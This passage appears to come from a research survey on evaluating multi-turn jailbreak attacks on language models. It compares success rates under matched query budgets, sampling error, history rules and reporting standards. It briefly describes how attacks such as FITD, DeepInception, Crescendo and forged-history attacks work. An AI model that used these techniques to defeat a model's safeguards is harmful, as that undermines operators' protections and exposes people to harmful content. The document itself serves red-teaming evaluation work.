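The 7.9 queries that Kulshreshtha and colleagues report seem to be an average over successful attacks only. Miah and colleagues include the failures. They divide the average effort per goal, $\bar{b}$, by the success rate:

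$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\text{ASR}}$$

They measure effort in turns for X-Teaming and Crescendo, in attempts for ActorAttack and FITD, in iterations for Chain of Attacks and AMA, and in reformulations for ICON. To remove the units, they divide the effort an attack takes against a defended model by the effort it takes against the undefended one. A result of 5 means each success takes five times as much effort with the defense in place.

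The division removes the units but not the limits on how high each count can go. ActorAttack and FITD make between one and three attempts, so their measured effort can at most triple, however strong the defense is. Effort measured in turns can increase by more. A score of 6 against one attack and 12 against another therefore doesn't show that the defense works twice as well against the second.

The score also becomes unstable when few attacks succeed. The defense scored about 122 against ICON, whose successes fell from 104 of the 120 goals (86.7%) to 2 (1.7%). That drop accounts for a factor of 52, and the attacker's extra effort for a factor of about 2.3. With the same effort, three successes would have given a score of about 81, and one success a score of about 244.

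## How results change when budgets are matched

An attack with more attempts usually succeeds more often, so one attack's published lead over another may come from a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench goals under two sets of rules. The first set kept each attack's original settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions with the target model per goal. The second set gave all five attacks the same limits: 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restart after a failed conversation. Both sets limited conversations to five exchanges.

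The five attacks were Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack, FITD ("foot in the door") and ActorBreaker. Chain of Attack plans a series of messages that move closer in meaning to the harmful goal. FITD starts from a harmless version of the request and works up to the real one. ActorBreaker builds its conversation around a person or thing connected with the goal. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the messages for all five, and GPT-4o judged the replies by the criterion assigned to each attack.

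The table gives the success rate with the original settings, then the rate with the common limits.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 79.3% | 24.1% → 24.8% | 72.3% → 73.0% | 61.0% → 57.9% |
| FITD | 86.8% → 79.3% | 71.1% → 65.4% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 93.1% → 88.7% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 80.5% | 81.1% → 45.9% | 97.5% → 84.3% | 83.7% → 62.9% |
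| X-Teaming | 87.9% → 71.7% | 56.6% → 31.8% | 89.9% → 69.2% | 76.6% → 45.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% → 30.8% | 35.2% → 15.1% | 59.8% → 23.9% | 52.2% → 25.2% |

The contrast is sharpest on GPT-5, where Chain of Attack's success rate fell 35 points and X-Teaming's fell 25, while Crescendo's stayed near 24%. X-Teaming looked more than twice as effective as Crescendo with the original settings, but its lead was 7 points with the common limits.

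### Which differences exceed the sampling error

A different set of 159 goals would have given somewhat different rates. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two success rates, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{159}}$$

The margins for the pairs in the table are between 6 and 11 points. All twelve drops for Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker are larger than their margins, but none of the eight changes for Crescendo and FITD exceeds its margin.

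The formula treats the two settings as separate samples, although both used the same goals. A goal-by-goal comparison would usually be more precise, so some of FITD's smaller drops may be real. FITD's rate on GPT-4o fell by 7.5 points, just under the margin of 8.2.

On Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming was 15.6 points ahead of Crescendo with the original settings and 12.6 points behind it with the common limits. Both gaps exceed the sampling error, but X-Teaming's remaining 7-point lead on GPT-5 does not.

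Requiring three judges to agree also changes the ranking of the attacks. On GPT-5, FITD falls from second place to last. When Zhang and colleagues applied both the common limits and the three judges, Crescendo came first on three targets and X-Teaming came first on GPT-5. But the two were never more than 7.5 points apart, and the gap was within the error on every target.

### What the larger budgets paid for

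Crescendo's stable results are easy to misread because its original settings allowed more retries per turn (ten instead of three) but no restarts. FITD's results also hardly changed, and it had no restarts either. Its original settings had it plan three sequences of messages instead of one, but it merged them into a single conversation. ActorBreaker, however, could start again with up to five different actors, and X-Teaming with up to ten strategies.

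The experiment therefore shows that Crescendo gains little from extra retries, but it may still gain from other increases in budget. In the original experiments with GPT-4, its success rate was far higher with ten conversations per task than with one.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also ran X-Teaming with a limit of 20 interactions, which helps to separate retries from restarts. A single strategy can use at most 20 interactions, so any further queries have to go into new conversations.

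| Target model | 10 interactions, one strategy | 20 interactions, one strategy | 50 interactions, up to ten strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 31.8% | 32.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.2% | 74.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.3% | 47.8% | 76.6% |

On GPT-5, doubling X-Teaming's interactions within one conversation added about 1 point, while allowing new conversations added 24. The pattern was similar on the two Llama models. GPT-4o was the only model on which the extra interactions added more than the new conversations. Forbidding new conversations can therefore affect X-Teaming's results more than the number of queries does.

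The limit of 10 interactions may also not have covered every query. Chain of Attack compares each reply with one that the target model gives without any history, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those extra replies counted. FITD's own refusal check contacts the target model directly. Zhang and colleagues removed this check in a later experiment because it bypassed their framework, but they don't mention removing it here. If the check was still in place, FITD's 65.4% on GPT-5 may have taken more than 10 queries per goal.

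### A reversed ranking of two single-turn attacks

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger reversal, though with single-turn attacks and only 50 goals. On Vicuna 7B, they compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, with rewriting, which has the target model itself rephrase the request until a version gets an answer.

At first, DeepInception got one response per goal, while rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds each, or up to 25 responses. Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. Nguyen and colleagues then gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. Rewriting's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%.

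Even with only 50 goals, both gaps are well outside the sampling error of 16 to 19 points. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the number of responses may not explain the whole change, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and each revision depends on the ones before it. Rewriting also needs extra calls to rephrase and check prompts, so the two attacks still didn't use the same total number of calls. The researchers didn't repeat the complete experiment, and they don't claim that either attack is better in general.

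More attempts alone could explain DeepInception's half of the reversal, its rise to 66%. Five independent attempts with an average success rate of 32% can succeed on up to 85% of goals.

### Is a conversation more than repeated sampling?

The same reasoning applies to the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn ones. Five messages in a conversation give the attacker five chances to get a harmful reply. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) is usually cited for this objection. Novikova and colleagues, who respond to it in their paper on R3, summarize it as arguing that repeated sampling may explain most of the success of multi-turn jailbreaks. If that is right, an attacker who sent the same number of messages separately, each as a new conversation, would do about as well.

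*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attack succeeded in 86% of cases with five turns and 35% with one. The paper credits the increase to the attacker's gradual steering and its use of earlier replies. But five independent attempts that each succeed 35% of the time would succeed at least once in up to 88% of cases. Because 88% is an upper limit, steering may still have contributed, but comparing five turns with one attempt can't separate its effect from that of the extra attempts.

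Nguyen and colleagues tested how often repeating a request succeeds without any attack. They sent Llama 2 7B each of their 50 requests 100 times in its original wording, using the default randomness setting of a common program for running models. With one response per request, their strictest judge found no successes. With 100, the same judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, though an informal check by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%. The best of the eight attacks they tried on this model reached 30% with the same judge, but the judge scored at most five responses per request for each attack.

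Some of the 50% may come from mistakes by the judge, which had 100 chances per request to make one. The experiment also used a small model from 2023. Even so, it shows why a multi-turn test needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. For an attack that gets five replies per goal, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unchanged request five times as well as once. A stronger baseline would use a good single-turn attack. *SEMA-Auto* applies this standard to tests that count a success at any turn, where a multi-turn attack is the weaker one if it does worse than a single-turn attack with the same number of attempts.

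*David vs. Goliath* (2026) compares multi-turn and single-message attacks in a different setting, where one model learns through reinforcement learning to jailbreak another AI agent. On the hardest training tasks, the attacker's success rate peaked at 77.4% with up to three turns and at 73.1% with a single message and a higher length limit. The attacker hardly used the extra length, and its messages settled at about 70 tokens in both cases. The extra turns added at most about 4 percentage points here, but these are peak rates from training and are weak evidence of how the attackers would do on new tasks.

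### Gains that remain at equal budgets

There is good evidence that how an attack writes its messages matters even when the budget is fixed. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's method of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying them, then compared this hybrid, CrescendoX, with X-Teaming on 21 models. Both attacks had 20 interactions, three retries per turn, no restarts and the same judge, so the main difference was how they wrote the messages.

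CrescendoX did better than X-Teaming on all 21 models, and on 18 of them the gap exceeds the sampling error. On Llama 3 8B, CrescendoX succeeded on 71.1% of goals and X-Teaming on 47.8%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 24.5% and 3.1%. Because the number of attempts was equal, differences this large must mean that some conversations are better than others.

CrescendoX beat Crescendo on 19 of the 21 models, all except the two Claude models, but it may have used more of the 20 interactions. Crescendo retries only after a refusal, while CrescendoX uses X-Teaming's rules, which call for a retry whenever a reply fails to improve on the best score so far.

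R3's lead over other multi-turn attacks under equal query limits supports the same conclusion. Novikova and colleagues report that versions of R3 with the same retry budget differ by 20 points depending on what the attacker remembers, which they argue is hard to explain by resampling alone. The averages in their ablation differ by 15 points. That is still evidence against blind repetition, but a single-turn attacker such as PAIR can also learn from refusals.

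Both results compare multi-turn attacks with each other, so neither answers the original objection. Novikova and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a comparison with repeated single-turn attempts at equal budgets to future work. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that multi-turn attacks differ in quality and not just in the number of attempts. It is still unclear how much the best attacks gain from the conversation itself.

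The size of an attack's lead can also depend on how many runs the budget allows. Zhang and colleagues repeated complete attacks up to 15 times with each of two ways of writing messages, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more slowly but ended up at a similar level. Crescendo's would therefore have a clear lead in a one-run test but almost none in a test with 15 runs.

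For this reason, a curve of success against budget is more useful than a single rate. *MJ* (2026), which trains a model to carry out multi-turn attacks, reports two such curves. One varies the number of turns in a single conversation from one to five, and the other varies the number of five-turn conversations from one to five. Success generally rose along both. On the harder target models, where a single conversation succeeded less often, extra conversations closed much of the gap. The first curve can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of repeated attempts, since every additional turn is also another chance to succeed. Together, the curves still show how much restarts add when the number of turns per conversation is fixed.

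### What equal query counts leave unequal

Suppose three attackers each get ten target queries to learn the murderer's name from the bookshop's chatbot. The first can only send messages, so after ten queries the history contains ten exchanges, including every refusal. The second can rewind, so she may delete five exchanges and keep five cooperative ones. The third can forge replies, and she sends ten different invented conversations, each as long as she likes. Their query budgets are equal, but the model responds to very different histories, and the third attacker's histories never include the model's own refusals.

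The same problem affects comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. When He and colleagues gave PAIR five queries to match their five-turn conversations, the target model never saw PAIR's earlier attempts. In effect, PAIR starts a new conversation after every refusal but keeps a record of what went wrong. When an attacker stays in one conversation, the refusals remain in the target model's context. If PAIR wins such a comparison, the reason could be that single messages work better or that the target model can't see the failed attempts.

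Attacks allowed the same number of retries may use them differently. Zhang and colleagues allowed all five attacks three retries per turn, but Crescendo retries after a refusal, X-Teaming retries after any reply that doesn't raise the score, and Chain of Attack decides based on how close the reply's meaning is to the goal. Counting turns instead of queries doesn't solve this. Miah and colleagues note that Chain of Attack can go back or stay on the same turn from one iteration to the next, so its turn count doesn't show how many iterations it ran.

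To separate the effect of the history rules from the effect of the query limit, a tester would need to run the same attack under messages-only, rewinding and forged-history rules, each with several query limits. No published study seems to do this.

Wei, Lee and Erichson come closest to comparing histories at matched budgets. They continued failed attacks from the full history, the best exchange, or a shortened history, and on two of their target models they varied the number of additional turns from one to five. The shortened history had the highest success rate at every number of turns, so at least in this case, the best choice of history didn't depend on the budget. But all three histories contain only replies that the target model wrote, and the budget is measured in turns.

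Their query counts show how much that unit can hide. The table gives the average number of target queries per goal on which the first attack failed, including the queries needed to find the shortened history. The attack had up to five additional turns in every column.

| Attack | Full history | Up to the best exchange | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 17.1 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8.6 |

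With ActorBreaker, the shortened history raised the success rate by 5 points more than the full history did, but it took 40% more queries, so the extra attempts may explain the gain. With X-Teaming, the shortened history added 8.6 points more than the full history and used slightly fewer queries. This is the best evidence here that the choice of history can affect the success rate when the number of queries is about the same. The shortened history also did better on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest targets, where X-Teaming reached 33.9% with it and 22.0% with the full history, using about 18 queries in both cases.

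### What a result must state

Two success rates are comparable only if a reader can check that the tests gave the attacker the same access and the same opportunities. Each report should therefore include:

- The model version, the interface and the date of the test, since providers change what their interfaces accept.
- The history permissions. The report should say whether the attacker could rewind, restart, edit replies, forge them or write the system message, and what the attacker remembered after a rewind or restart.
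- The budget in every unit, including turns, target queries, retries, conversations, strategies, and calls to attacker and judge models. Both the limits and the amounts used matter, as do any queries spent on other models to prepare a forged conversation.
- The stopping rule for a conversation and for the whole series of attempts, and whether a harmful reply counts at any turn or only at the last.
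- The judge's version, instructions and threshold, which parts of the conversation it read, and whether it also guided the attack.
- A full log for each goal, with every message and reply in order. It should include failed calls and removed turns, and mark each reply that the attacker edited or forged.
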